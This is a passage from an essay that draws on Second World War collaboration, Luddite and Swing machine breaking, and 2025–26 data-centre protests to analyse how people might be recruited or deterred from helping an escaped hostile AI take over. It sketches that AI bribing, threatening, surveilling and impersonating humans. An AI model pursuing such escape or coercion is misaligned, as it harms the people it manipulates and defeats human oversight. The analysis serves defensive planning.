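The purges are therefore evidence about what happens to collaborators after a failed takeover. They suggest that people who openly fought for a hostile AI, or betrayed others to it, could expect severe punishment, especially if their cases came up in the first year. Suppliers and officials could expect a slower and milder process, or perhaps none. If the takeover succeeded, other people would not be able to punish the AI's helpers, and the only threat to them would be the AI itself.

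## Whether the prospect of punishment deterred wartime collaboration

By the time of the trials of 1944 and 1945, Germany had already received the collaborators' help. To prevent collaboration, the exiled governments and the resistance had to frighten people during the occupation, when nobody knew who would win the war. They used laws, broadcasts, lists of names and killings.

### Laws made in exile

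The Norwegian government in exile said from 1941 that it intended to try collaborators, and in 1942 it made membership of Nasjonal Samling a crime. The Belgian government tightened its treason laws in December 1942. The Dutch government drafted its main decree a year later, according to *Failures and mistakes* (de Haan, 2010). The decree covered exposing other people to enemy violence as well as helping the enemy directly, and it brought back the death penalty, which the Netherlands had abolished in civilian law in 1886. Two decrees in 1944 dealt with disloyal civil servants and with people who had committed no specific crime but had not behaved as loyal citizens.

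The Dutch decree can't have deterred a man who informed on his neighbour in 1941, because it didn't exist yet. Courts could still use it against him because it was retroactive.

The governments also struggled to tell people about their laws, since the Germans controlled the newspapers. In Norway the Germans confiscated most private radios in 1941 but let members of Nasjonal Samling keep theirs. Party members, who faced punishment under the law, were therefore among those best able to hear about it from London.

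In 1937, however, the Dutch government had told civil servants to stay in their posts after an invasion for as long as they could serve the population. An official who believed he was obeying his own government would not think that a law against traitors applied to him. Karel Johannes Frederiks, who ran the interior ministry until 1944, cited the 1937 instructions after the war to defend what he had done. De Haan writes that Frederiks seemed to accept sacrificing the Jewish population for the welfare of the majority. Of the 1,054 mayors in office when the occupation began, 726 stayed until it ended.

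### Broadcasts, blacklists and killings

Broadcasters in London could threaten people by name. In May 1944 Pierre Dac, a comedian on the Free French radio service, told the Vichy propaganda minister Philippe Henriot that his gravestone would say he had died for Hitler, shot by the French. Resistance fighters shot Henriot in Paris the following month.

Blacklists threatened more people and were drawn up less carefully. In August 1942 the American magazine *Life* printed the names of French people whom the underground had supposedly marked to be killed or tried. One was the singer Maurice Chevalier, who was performing again soon after the war.

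Resistance groups also killed many less famous people. In Denmark they killed about 400, mostly suspected informers. In February 1943, a Dutch resistance group shot General Hendrik Seyffardt, the figurehead of the Dutch volunteers fighting for Germany. The SS later murdered more than 50 Dutch people in reprisal for such attacks.

Reprisals may be one reason many people disliked the killings. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, cites a count of private letters that the Vichy authorities opened around Montpellier in December 1943. Of 4,352 letters that mentioned acts Vichy called terrorism, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. The writers may have guessed that a censor would read their letters, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

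The killings did not end betrayal either. Kalyvas also cites the historian Walter Laqueur's judgment that between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people to betrayal within its own ranks than to German action. There might have been more informers without the killings, but we can't observe the people who were too frightened to inform.

### When helping pays

A threat of punishment after the war is unreliable because the punishment comes only if the occupier is defeated and the helper is caught. Suppose that helping the occupier brings an immediate gain worth 10, and that punishment would be a loss worth 100. The expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that the occupier is defeated and by the chance that the helper is then caught.

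If detection is certain and the occupier has an even chance of winning, the expected cost is 50, and helping is a bad bargain. If the occupier has a 90% chance of winning, the expected cost is 10, the same as the gain. Above 90%, helping pays. The threshold depends on the other numbers:

| Gain | Penalty | Chance of being caught if the occupier loses | Helping pays once the occupier's chance of winning exceeds |
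|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 200 | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 100 | 20% | 50% |
| 40 | 100 | 100% | 60% |

Deterrence is weakest when the occupier is most likely to win, which is when a country most needs it. Doubling the penalty helps only a little, and halving the chance of being caught returns the threshold to 90%. A suspect can usually reduce the chance of being caught by more than a government can increase a penalty that is already death.

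Unlike punishment after the war, killings by the resistance don't depend on who wins. If being shot counts as a loss of 100 and collaborating as a gain of 10, a 10% chance of being shot next month cancels the gain, even if the occupier is certain to win. But the resistance has to be able to reach the people it threatens, which is hardest where the occupier is strongest.

The calculation also leaves out people who have already collaborated. Someone who already expects to be executed faces no greater punishment for helping again, and an occupier's victory is his best hope of escaping it. The Earl of Carlisle, a British envoy to America in 1778, complained that his side's only friends there were "those who are absolutely ruined for us". Some armies have deliberately put their recruits in this position. In Guatemala, according to research that Kalyvas cites, the army armed its village militias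 only after they had killed guerrillas and guerrillas had killed some of them. After that, the militiamen could not easily change sides.

### Whether people changed sides as Germany weakened

If people reasoned in this way, fewer should have joined the German side after its defeats at El Alamein and Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43, but the evidence for this is mixed.

The clearest shift was in the occupied Soviet Union. Kalyvas, drawing on a history by Matthew Cooper, reports that 10–20% of the Soviet partisans in 1944 had once collaborated with the Germans, and that more people joined the partisans as German defeat became obvious. Fear of punishment was probably only part of the reason, because the partisans also conscripted people. Cooper estimated that from the spring of 1942 at least 80% of recruits joined unwillingly or because they had no alternative.

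In Norway, membership of Nasjonal Samling peaked at about 43,000 in the autumn of 1943, months after the German defeat at Stalingrad and well over a year after the exiled government had made membership a crime. This suggests that neither the law nor the defeat caused members to leave in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about new recruits, because the total includes people who had joined in 1940 and stayed. Monthly counts of people joining and leaving would be a better test.

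The French Milice, a force that hunted the resistance for Vichy, is a harder case for anyone who believes in deterrence. Vichy founded it in January 1943, days before the Germans surrendered at Stalingrad, so everyone who joined did so after the war had begun to turn. Kalyvas cites a study by Paul Jankowski, who used court records to find out why men in Marseille had joined:

| Main reason for joining | Approximate share |
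|---|---|
| To avoid compulsory labour in Germany | Between a quarter and a third |
| Jobs and privileges | 10% |
| Conviction | 5% |
| Pressure from family and friends | 5% |
| Several reasons at once | The rest |

Some men signed up the day their labour summons arrived. One explained that joining the Milice was simpler than leaving for the resistance, which might have brought reprisals against his family. Men in court had good reason to play down their beliefs, so the 5% may be too low. Still, the labour draft was an immediate threat when they joined, while a trial was a possibility some years away. In the calculation, avoiding the draft adds to the gain from collaborating, and raising that gain from 10 to 40 makes collaboration worthwhile at much lower odds of a German victory.

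### Control and loyalty

Kalyvas thinks the best predictor of whether people collaborate with an armed group in a civil war is whether the group controls the place where they live. By control he means that its troops and officials can move about safely by day and night and can keep the other side out. He accepts that loyalty matters, especially at the start of a war and to a small committed minority, but argues that as a war goes on, most people put survival first.

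A group that controls a village gains collaborators in several ways. It can punish anyone who works against it and protect those who work for it from the other side's revenge. It can register the inhabitants, notice strangers, and hand out land or jobs. Its presence also suggests that it will win. Once it has conscripted the young men, their parents have a reason to want it to succeed.

Kalyvas agrees that popular support can also help an army gain control of a place. His best evidence that control itself produces cooperation comes from the Vietnam War, when the South Vietnamese government forced peasants out of their villages and into refugee camps. Many resented the move and became more sympathetic to the Vietcong, the communist insurgents. Yet most cooperated with the government once they lived under its armed control, and the camps never became a serious security problem.

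Kalyvas describes this kind of evidence as anecdotal. His more systematic tests are about violence, so they bear on collaboration only indirectly. He used interviews and court archives to reconstruct the civil war of the 1940s in about seventy villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece. He predicted that an armed group would kill selected individuals mostly where it had the upper hand but not full control, because few people dare to help the enemy under a group's complete control, and few dare to tell the group whom to kill where its control is weak. The results broadly supported the theory (Kalyvas 2012, *Empirics II*). He also found that people who took revenge usually did so when retaliation was unlikely, which suggests they responded to threats.

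American military records from Vietnam showed the same pattern for killings by the Vietcong. However, a review of later research, Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, describes several findings that fit less well:

- In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, Gonzalo Vargas found that paramilitaries could pick out individual victims even in districts that the guerrillas nearly controlled. They got most of their information from guerrillas who had changed sides, so they had less need of local informers.
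- Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found that Israel used selective violence more in areas largely controlled by Palestinian factions. They attribute this to Israel's far greater power, which helped it obtain information there.
- Laia Balcells studied the Spanish Civil War, which had fixed front lines. The first killings of civilians behind those lines were worst in towns where the rival parties had been closely matched in elections before the war, so old political loyalties still mattered.

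The findings from Colombia and Israel are relevant to AI because they suggest that a side with enough information can reach people in places it doesn't control.

### Fighting against one's own people

Ethnic groups are a closer comparison to species than political parties are, because people rarely choose their ethnicity and can't easily leave it. Even so, people often fight for the other side. Kalyvas notes that more Algerians fought for France than against it during Algeria's war of independence, and that more than a million Soviet citizens fought on the German side in the Second World War. Around 2000, Turkey was paying 95,000 militia members in its Kurdish areas about $115 a month each to fight Kurdish insurgents. One member said that men in his village who refused had their homes burned.

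According to *Ethnic Defection in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2008), the best predictors of ethnic defection are how much territory each side controls and how much violence the insurgents have already used. Violence by insurgents can create enemies among the people they claim to represent. In his 2006 book, Kalyvas gives the example of a Chechen who took up arms for Russia after a rebel leader killed his father in front of the family. The 2008 article also stresses that defection often begins with an organisation that wants collaborators and can recruit them, and without a recruiter many of these people would have stayed at home.

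Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, puts more weight on fighting among insurgents. In Iraq, Sunni insurgents sided with the state when rival Sunni factions began killing them. Staniland developed his explanation from that case and then examined it in Kashmir and Sri Lanka. His explanation implies that a human resistance that turned on its own members could drive some of them to an AI for protection.

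Both explanations have an important limit when applied to AI. An Algerian who joined the French army was joining other people and could imagine an ordinary life after a French victory, but someone asked to help an AI take over may not be able to imagine such a life.

### Patriots on both sides

A person who changes sides can still feel loyal. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) examines France under German occupation because it was a very nationalistic country where most people nevertheless accepted or supported collaboration. Both resisters and collaborators were French nationalists, so nationalism can't explain why some people resisted and others didn't.

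In their explanation, right-wing nationalists expected Germany to win and saw collaboration as a chance to crush the French left. The nationalists' persecution of the left then gave it a reason to resist.

This is a detailed study of one country, and France was unusual because Germany left it a government of its own. The expectation of a German victory also explains the choice to collaborate in 1940 better than it explains what Vichy did later. Kocher and colleagues note that Vichy passed up later chances to break with Germany. By then a German victory looked much less likely, but Vichy's leaders had already done enough to be tried for treason. They may have been too deeply committed to change sides, like the Earl of Carlisle's friends.

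If humans behaved the same way, many people who helped an AI would say they were doing it for humanity. They might argue that resistance was hopeless and that cooperation would save lives, or that the AI would at least keep their political enemies out of power. Appeals to human loyalty would not move them, because they would think they were already loyal.

### Punishment when the enemy is an AI

Because no human court could try an AI's helpers after a successful takeover, the threat of prison would work best just after the AI escapes, when governments are still in control and few people expect it to win. This is also when the AI would most need someone to rent a building or sign a contract. A law against knowingly helping such an AI would deter more people if governments passed and publicized it before an escape than if they applied it retroactively, as the Dutch did with wartime collaborators.

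Kalyvas's argument about control is encouraging at this stage, because an escaped AI would hold no territory. But control doesn't prevent all secret help. He reports that the Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet that the government controlled. An AI might also be able to watch and threaten people through their phones and computers, without the soldiers an occupying army needed in the 1940s. Nobody knows how far that could replace physical control.

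People may also doubt that a victorious AI would keep its promises, but this doubt, like the fear of prison, deters them much less once they think the AI has nearly won. Suppose the AI offers a helper a reward worth 10 if it wins, and human courts would certainly impose a penalty of 100 if it loses. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, the expected penalty is 10 and the expected reward is at most 9, so even a helper who trusts the AI completely should refuse. If it has a 99% chance, the expected penalty falls to 1, and helping is worthwhile for anyone who sees slightly more than a one in ten chance that the AI will keep its promise.

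People whose help could change the outcome would have a better reason to refuse. The calculation treats the outcome as fixed, which was reasonable for a young man in Marseille, who could not change the result of the war by joining the Milice. It would not be reasonable for an engineer whose help could decide whether an AI escaped. If she expected to suffer under the AI's rule, helping it would make that suffering more likely.

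A government could offer leniency to people who had already helped the AI, in exchange for early information. The offer might tempt a few people to start helping by making it look less dangerous. But it would also give frightened helpers something to hope for other than the AI's victory.

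## What the Luddites and other machine breakers achieved

Organised opposition could leave collaborators with less to hand over to a hostile AI, and the history of machine breaking gives some idea of how well such opposition works. British workers tried to keep machines, or particular uses of them, out of their trades from at least 1675 until the 1830s. The most famous were the Luddites, who broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816. Their aims were narrower than the general dislike of new technology that their name now suggests.

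### From stocking frames to power looms

The movement began among framework knitters in the villages around Nottingham. They made stockings on hand-operated frames, which most of them rented from merchants called hosiers. The historian Carl Griffin points out in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that the frames had been in use for about two centuries. The knitters were angry that hosiers had cut their pay, hired people who had never served an apprenticeship, and used extra-wide frames to make cheap, poor-quality goods known as "cut-ups".

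In February 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold began by disabling frames rather than breaking them. They went into workshops, removed the jack-wires and left them in local churches, to be held until the employers agreed to fair terms. The employers did not agree. On 11 March, after magistrates broke up a protest in Nottingham, some of the crowd went to Arnold and smashed about 60 frames. A public meeting two weeks later condemned the attacks but also restored the old rates of pay, and by late April the area was quiet.

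Trade worsened that autumn, and hosiers used the wide frames to replace men with lower-paid women. On 10 November a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth in Bulwell. One attacker was shot dead, but the others got in and destroyed the furniture and every wide frame, leaving the standard frames alone.

The knitters claimed to follow "Ned Ludd", supposedly an apprentice who had once taken a hammer to a stocking frame. Workers in other trades and counties soon borrowed the name:

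| Region | Workers | Machines attacked | Main grievances |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | Framework knitters | Stocking frames, especially wide ones | Pay cuts, untrained labour and shoddy goods |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand | Shearing frames | The machines did the croppers' own job |
| Lancashire and Cheshire | Cotton workers, joined by coal miners and others | Power looms | Low wages, expensive food and competition from the looms |

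The Yorkshire croppers come closest to the popular image of the Luddites, because a new machine was replacing them. They began breaking shearing frames near Huddersfield in February 1812. Within two weeks of reaching Leeds, they had destroyed most of the frames outside the largest mills or frightened the owners into disabling them.

The large mills were harder to attack. About 300 people wrecked one at Horbury on 9 April, but a few days later soldiers stationed in William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds fought off another crowd, and two Luddites died. Some croppers then decided to kill the mill owners. Cartwright survived an attempt on his life, but later that month gunmen killed another owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from Huddersfield market.

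Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, estimates that machine breakers damaged about 1,000 of the 25,000 frames in the East Midlands. The outbreaks of 1811 and 1812 cost perhaps £100,000 across all three regions. Smaller waves of frame breaking followed in the Midlands until early 1817.

### Soldiers and hangings

In early 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame breaking from 14 years' exile in a penal colony to death. The poet Lord Byron, one of the few members to object, asked the government, "Can you commit a whole country to their own prisons?", according to the historian Matthew Smith in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*. Frame breaking in the Midlands continued into March despite the threat.

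The government also sent 12,000 troops, according to Horn and to Hobsbawm (1952) in *The machine breakers*. That was more than the Duke of Wellington took on his first expedition to fight the French in Portugal and Spain, in 1808, though he later commanded a much larger army.

Accounts of the hangings differ mainly because some cover only Yorkshire. A special court at York hanged 17 men in January 1813, while Horn counts more than 30 Luddites hanged across England in 1812 and 1813. Three of the York men were hanged for Horsfall's murder, and the other 14 on a single day the following week. Only eight men had stood trial for the attack on Rawfolds, according to the history blog Luddite Bicentenary's *The trial of the men accused of attacking Rawfolds Mill* (2013), so at least six of the 14 must have been hanged for other crimes. Those eight were charged with riotously beginning to demolish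 a mill, not with breaking frames. The new law therefore mattered less to the outcome at York than its fame suggests.

### Oaths, silence and informers

The Luddites had to prevent betrayal, as people resisting an occupation do. A proclamation dated 23 December 1811 and signed in Ned Lud's name threatened death to anyone who gave the authorities information. It also threatened constables who made enquiries (The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*).

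Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although a secret committee of officials and leading hosiers had £2,000 to spend on rewards for information, a fortune to a knitter. He thinks many small employers knew who had broken their frames and kept quiet out of sympathy. They did have reason to dislike the big hosiers who undercut them, but they had also read or heard the threats, and nobody can now tell how much of their silence was loyalty and how much was fear.

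An informer's statement from Barnsley in 1812, reprinted in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, describes how a secret committee in Yorkshire tried to protect itself. Recruits swore never to name its members, on pain of being "sent out of this world by the first brother" who met them, and to pursue traitors with "unceasing vengeance". To identify himself, a member covered his right eye with his right hand, and a fellow Luddite answered by covering his left eye with his left. According to the informer, the committee refused to admit Irishmen because it feared they would reveal the secret.

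The man who gave this statement was an Englishman who sat on the committee, which had kept out the Irish. His report that 8,000 men were nearly ready to fight around Sheffield was hearsay, and informers had an incentive to exaggerate. But he named John Eadon as one of the men who had sworn him in, and the York court convicted a John Eadon of administering an unlawful oath.

Horsfall's killers were also betrayed by a fellow plotter, Benjamin Walker, who became the prosecution's main witness. Walker was a cropper in the same shop as two of them, George Mellor and Thomas Smith. Mellor had told the authorities nothing during nearly three months in prison, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The execution of George Mellor, William Thorpe & Thomas Smith* (2013), but his silence made no difference once Walker talked.

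Walker had a stronger reason to talk than any villager in Nottinghamshire, since he could expect to hang if he didn't. A hostile AI's human helpers would be in a similar position. The more helpers it had, and the worse the crimes they had committed together, the more likely one of them would be to save himself by giving evidence. But the authorities may have discouraged later informers. According to the history blog Executed Today, Walker never received the £2,000 reward they had advertised and ended up begging in London.

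Magistrates also paid people to infiltrate workers' societies. The best known was "Oliver the Spy", who toured former Luddite districts in 1817 and told local radicals that 70,000 men in London were waiting for the signal to rise. *The Pentrich Rising*, an account of the failed revolt that followed, describes a time when nobody could trust a stranger. An AI that could pose as thousands of strangers might spread the same distrust among people organising against it.

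### Captain Swing and the threshing machines

Farm labourers had more lasting success in 1830 when they attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from the rest of the plant. Men had done this by beating the crop with a flail, and the work could provide up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

The riots began in the Elham Valley in Kent, where a group of men warned farmers to stop using their machines. Some farmers complied. On 24 August the men destroyed a machine belonging to a farmer who hadn't, and they destroyed many more in the following weeks. The court could have sentenced the first men it convicted to seven years' transportation, but it gave them four days in jail, partly because it feared reprisals. Labourers elsewhere took this as a sign that the machine breakers had been right, and the attacks spread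 across southern and eastern England. Many attacks followed a threatening letter signed "Swing".

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the unrest. They located the machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them and adding those listed in farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, they compared these locations with those of more than 3,000 recorded incidents between 1830 and 1832, including arson and attacks on officials as well as machine breaking. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

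The machines may not have caused that difference. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil, which affected machine ownership but which farmers had not chosen. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, heavy soil had made no clear difference to unrest.

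This method gives an estimate of about 6.5 extra riots for each recorded machine, compared with fewer than 0.4 from a simple comparison of parishes. The larger figure is hard to take literally, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Many machines never appeared in the records, so each recorded one probably represents several. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had advertisements that mentioned one. If the data contain about one machine in nine, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine. Even that would be too high if wheat-growing districts were more prone to riots in 1830 for another reason, such as a worse shortage of winter work.

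The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where labourers who lost their winter work could look for other jobs. Lost income seems to have driven the riots much more than dislike of the machines themselves.

### Why the threshing machines stayed away

Griffin cites figures from Hobsbawm and George Rudé showing that 19 Swing rioters were executed, 644 were sentenced to prison and 505 were transported to Australia. Yet Griffin reports that in many districts threshing machines did not come back into general use until the start of the 1840s. Horn thinks they took at least a generation to return in similar numbers across most of southern England.

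According to the abstract of a 2017 working paper by Caprettini and Voth, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, areas affected by the riots adopted new technology and took out patents more slowly for decades. The 2020 article does not repeat this finding, so the finding is weaker evidence than the historians' accounts of the machines themselves.

The labourers succeeded partly because many farmers and local officials had little wish to resist them. Hobsbawm quotes a magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire who reported that farmers were leaving their machines in the open for the crowds to destroy. Threshing machines saved farmers little where unemployed men were plentiful and the parish had to support them anyway. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, sharply reminded them that the law protected machines like any other property. The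 government could station soldiers in a cotton mill but not in every barn, and some farmers who repaired or replaced their machines had their property set on fire.

### Machine breaking in revolutionary France

Horn argues that machine breaking damaged industry more in France than in England, because French owners couldn't rely on the state to protect them. The largest attacks were around Rouen in Normandy, the centre of French efforts to copy English textile machinery. On 14 July 1789, the day Parisians stormed the Bastille, a few hundred woollen workers pushed past royal troops and destroyed spinning machines in the suburb of Saint-Sever. When the attacks ended that autumn, crowds in the area had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, which let one person spin many threads at once.

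In the metalworking town of Saint-Étienne, Jacques Sauvade had spent six years developing machinery to make cutlery and other metal goods. When fork makers gathered outside his workshop in September 1789, he promised to delay the project and gave the mayor two essential parts for safekeeping. By morning the parts had disappeared, and a crowd burned the workshop. Troops arrived too late, perhaps deliberately. Sauvade had invested 5,000 livres in the workshop and received 1,500 in compensation. He later moved his fork making to eastern France, where it prospered.

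In Troyes, a crowd murdered the mayor, who had supported the new spinning machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although this would put at least 800 people out of work. Several large firms dropped their plans to buy machines, and some employers later explained that the risk of attack by rioters was too high.

English manufacturers took more risks. After crowds destroyed James Hargreaves's spinning jennies in Lancashire in the 1760s, he moved to Nottinghamshire, which already had a reputation for machine breaking. Horn believes that he and others took such risks because they expected the state to support them. Most French textile manufacturers waited until Napoleon took power in 1799, when they thought the workforce was under control. In Horn's account, English machine breakers lacked the threat of revolutionary violence that French workers had.

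French authorities weren't always lenient, and they hanged six people for one night of rioting around Rouen. Employees at one workshop there fired on the crowd to protect the English machines they worked with. French industry also fell behind because the Revolution and the wars that followed disrupted trade and investment. Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, two earlier historians of French industry, concluded that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to mechanisation. Horn's best evidence against them is what manufacturers and officials wrote at the time, though manufacturers asking the government for money had reason to blame rioters for their difficulties.

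### Whether resistance was futile

The economic historians David Landes and Joel Mokyr are the best-known defenders of the view that machine breaking made no real difference. According to Horn, Mokyr portrays it as a last-ditch effort with little chance of success. Over the course of a century they are clearly right, since Britain mechanised anyway.

Hobsbawm thought this judged the workers by an aim most of them never had. He called much machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters who worked in scattered cottages and had no savings could hardly keep up a strike, because somebody would always go back to work. Breaking the frames guaranteed that work would stop. Machine breaking also gave employers a lasting reason for caution. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a parliamentary committee that he doubted wages in the coalfields of north-east England could be cut without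 endangering the mines and their machinery.

The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), also objected to judging people only by whether later events vindicated them. He wanted to rescue the Luddite cropper and the hand-loom weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity". A cropper who kept his trade for another five years gained something, even if his son became a factory worker.

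These are the main cases in which historians have looked for an effect:

| Place and date | How owners and authorities responded | What happened to the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Wiltshire woollen mills, 1802 | Armed guards protected one large mill, but officials couldn't find the ringleaders | Most owners held back for years, and gig mills, which raised the surface of the cloth, returned only after 1815 |
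| Nottingham hosiery, 1811–12 | The government sent troops, but some hosiers raised pay | The making of cut-ups stopped for a short time |
| Yorkshire woollen mills, 1812 | Soldiers defended large mills and the York court hanged 17 men | Shearing frames stopped for a short time |
| Southern England, 1830 | The courts punished rioters, but many farmers and magistrates gave way | Threshing machines stayed out of general use for about ten years or longer |
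| Northern and eastern France, 1789 | Local authorities often failed to protect owners, and Troyes banned mechanised spinning | Most textile manufacturers waited about ten years |

Delays tended to last longer where local owners and officials gave way. Hobsbawm gives the state much of the credit for the factory owners' victory, since most of the public, including many small employers, disliked the new machines. The state had not always sided with large employers. During weavers' riots in 1726 and 1727, the government urged both sides to settle, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. But between 1793 and 1820, according to Horn, Parliament passed more than 60 acts against collective action by workers. Similarly, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that earlier rulers had often blocked machines for fear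 of unrest, and that Britain industrialised first partly because its government sided with the inventors.

Profit may explain part of the pattern. Farmers gave up threshing machines easily because the machines earned them little, while a cotton manufacturer who gave up power looms risked bankruptcy. Governments and companies that expect AI to make them rich or protect them from rivals are more like the manufacturer.

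### A fight with employers

Almost nothing the machine breakers did suggests that they saw machines as a rival group. Lancashire crowds in 1779 destroyed spinning jennies with more than 24 spindles, which suited only factories, and spared the smaller ones that people could use at home. Luddites sent threatening letters to mill owners. Perhaps the closest any machine breakers came to hating a machine was in the Elham Valley, where a man shouted "Kill Her!" as his companions broke one, but even they had first asked the farmers to stop using the machines.

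Employers sometimes encouraged resistance to machines for their own reasons. Griffin mentions a farmer named Goose who bribed men to break a threshing machine in Norfolk in 1822, when large farms with machines were putting smaller farmers at a disadvantage. In 1834 an official accused cotton manufacturers of encouraging strikes against competitors who had enlarged their spinning machines first. Disputes about machines gave people new opportunities to attack human rivals, much as those who expect mixed coalitions of humans and AIs would predict.

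The machine breakers are poor evidence for species solidarity because their loyalties were to a trade or a village, and they often turned against other workers, such as women, the Irish and people who had not served an apprenticeship. They also never faced a machine that could bribe or threaten anyone. If they had, some of the workers they excluded might have been the first to listen to its offers.

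The machine breakers are better evidence that a determined minority can delay a technology when its owners doubt it is worth the trouble. A delay could give researchers time to make AI safer. But it might also move the technology elsewhere, as Sauvade moved his fork making. The woollen workers of south-west England resisted machines more successfully than those in Yorkshire, and their region lost much of its trade to Yorkshire. Similarly, keeping AI out of one country's power stations and army would do little to stop a hostile AI from finding an opportunity in another country.

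## What the anti-AI movement of 2025 and 2026 opposes and has achieved

Most organised opposition to AI in the United States concerns data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually the approval of local officials, so opponents have a site to protest at and officials to pressure.

Opponents of data centres held their first nationwide protests on 18 July 2026, with 142 events in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). HumansFirst coordinated the protests. Its co-founder Amy Kremer had helped lead the Tea Party, a right-wing movement against taxes and government overreach that emerged in 2009. Republican Texas had 18 events, the most of any state, and Democratic California had eight. Many events were small. About a dozen people came in both Atlanta and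 Tyler, Texas, and an organiser in the Californian desert counted around 50 in temperatures above 38°C. No national head count was available, so the 142 events are better evidence of how widely the opposition has spread than of how many people will protest.

HumansFirst's demands are milder than its name suggests, and a person could accept them all and still be enthusiastic about AI. The organisers wanted data centre developers to be open about their plans, protect water and health, create well-paid union jobs and face consequences for broken promises. Kremer and some of the other organisers opposed temporary bans on new data centres.

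Other groups object to the technology itself. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to the development of the most advanced systems, and the Future of Life Institute has long warned about AI's risks to society. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the bill closest to their concerns. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected to the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would probably affect people who collaborate with AI more than a rule about water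 use would, because anyone who hosted a banned system could no longer treat it as an ordinary customer.

### Projects blocked or delayed

Data Center Watch, a monitoring project run by the AI research firm 10a Labs, is the usual source for the movement's successes. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives the total for all of 2025 as $156 billion.

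The pace then slowed. Opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of the year. By September it had reached only 843, according to the Chinese news report *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (凤凰网, 2026).

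The movement may still have been gaining influence, because a count of blocked projects excludes those that developers were deterred from proposing. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists places that acted before any developer had applied. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached its neighbours. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

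The totals also need caution because a delayed project may still go ahead, and opposition is rarely the only obstacle. One developer in Wake County, North Carolina, abandoned a 190-acre site after months of protests and petitions, but blamed changes to the zoning rules. The largest American technology companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026). Companies pay for projects over years, so simply subtracting the totals from this figure would be misleading, but they were clearly still building a great deal.

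State governments have gone less far than towns. New York paused permits for large data centres for one year. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres needing 20 megawatts or more, but the governor blocked it. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new connections to the electricity grid and ordered an audit.

Local bans also do not apply to projects just over the boundary. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, where the moratorium had no force.

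### Ballots and council seats

On 3 November 2026, the day of the congressional midterms, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data centre development.

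In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists five Ohio communities where measures won more than 70% of the vote. These places are not typical of the country, because citizens had to care enough to organise a vote. More than half of the measures nationwide began as citizens' initiatives.

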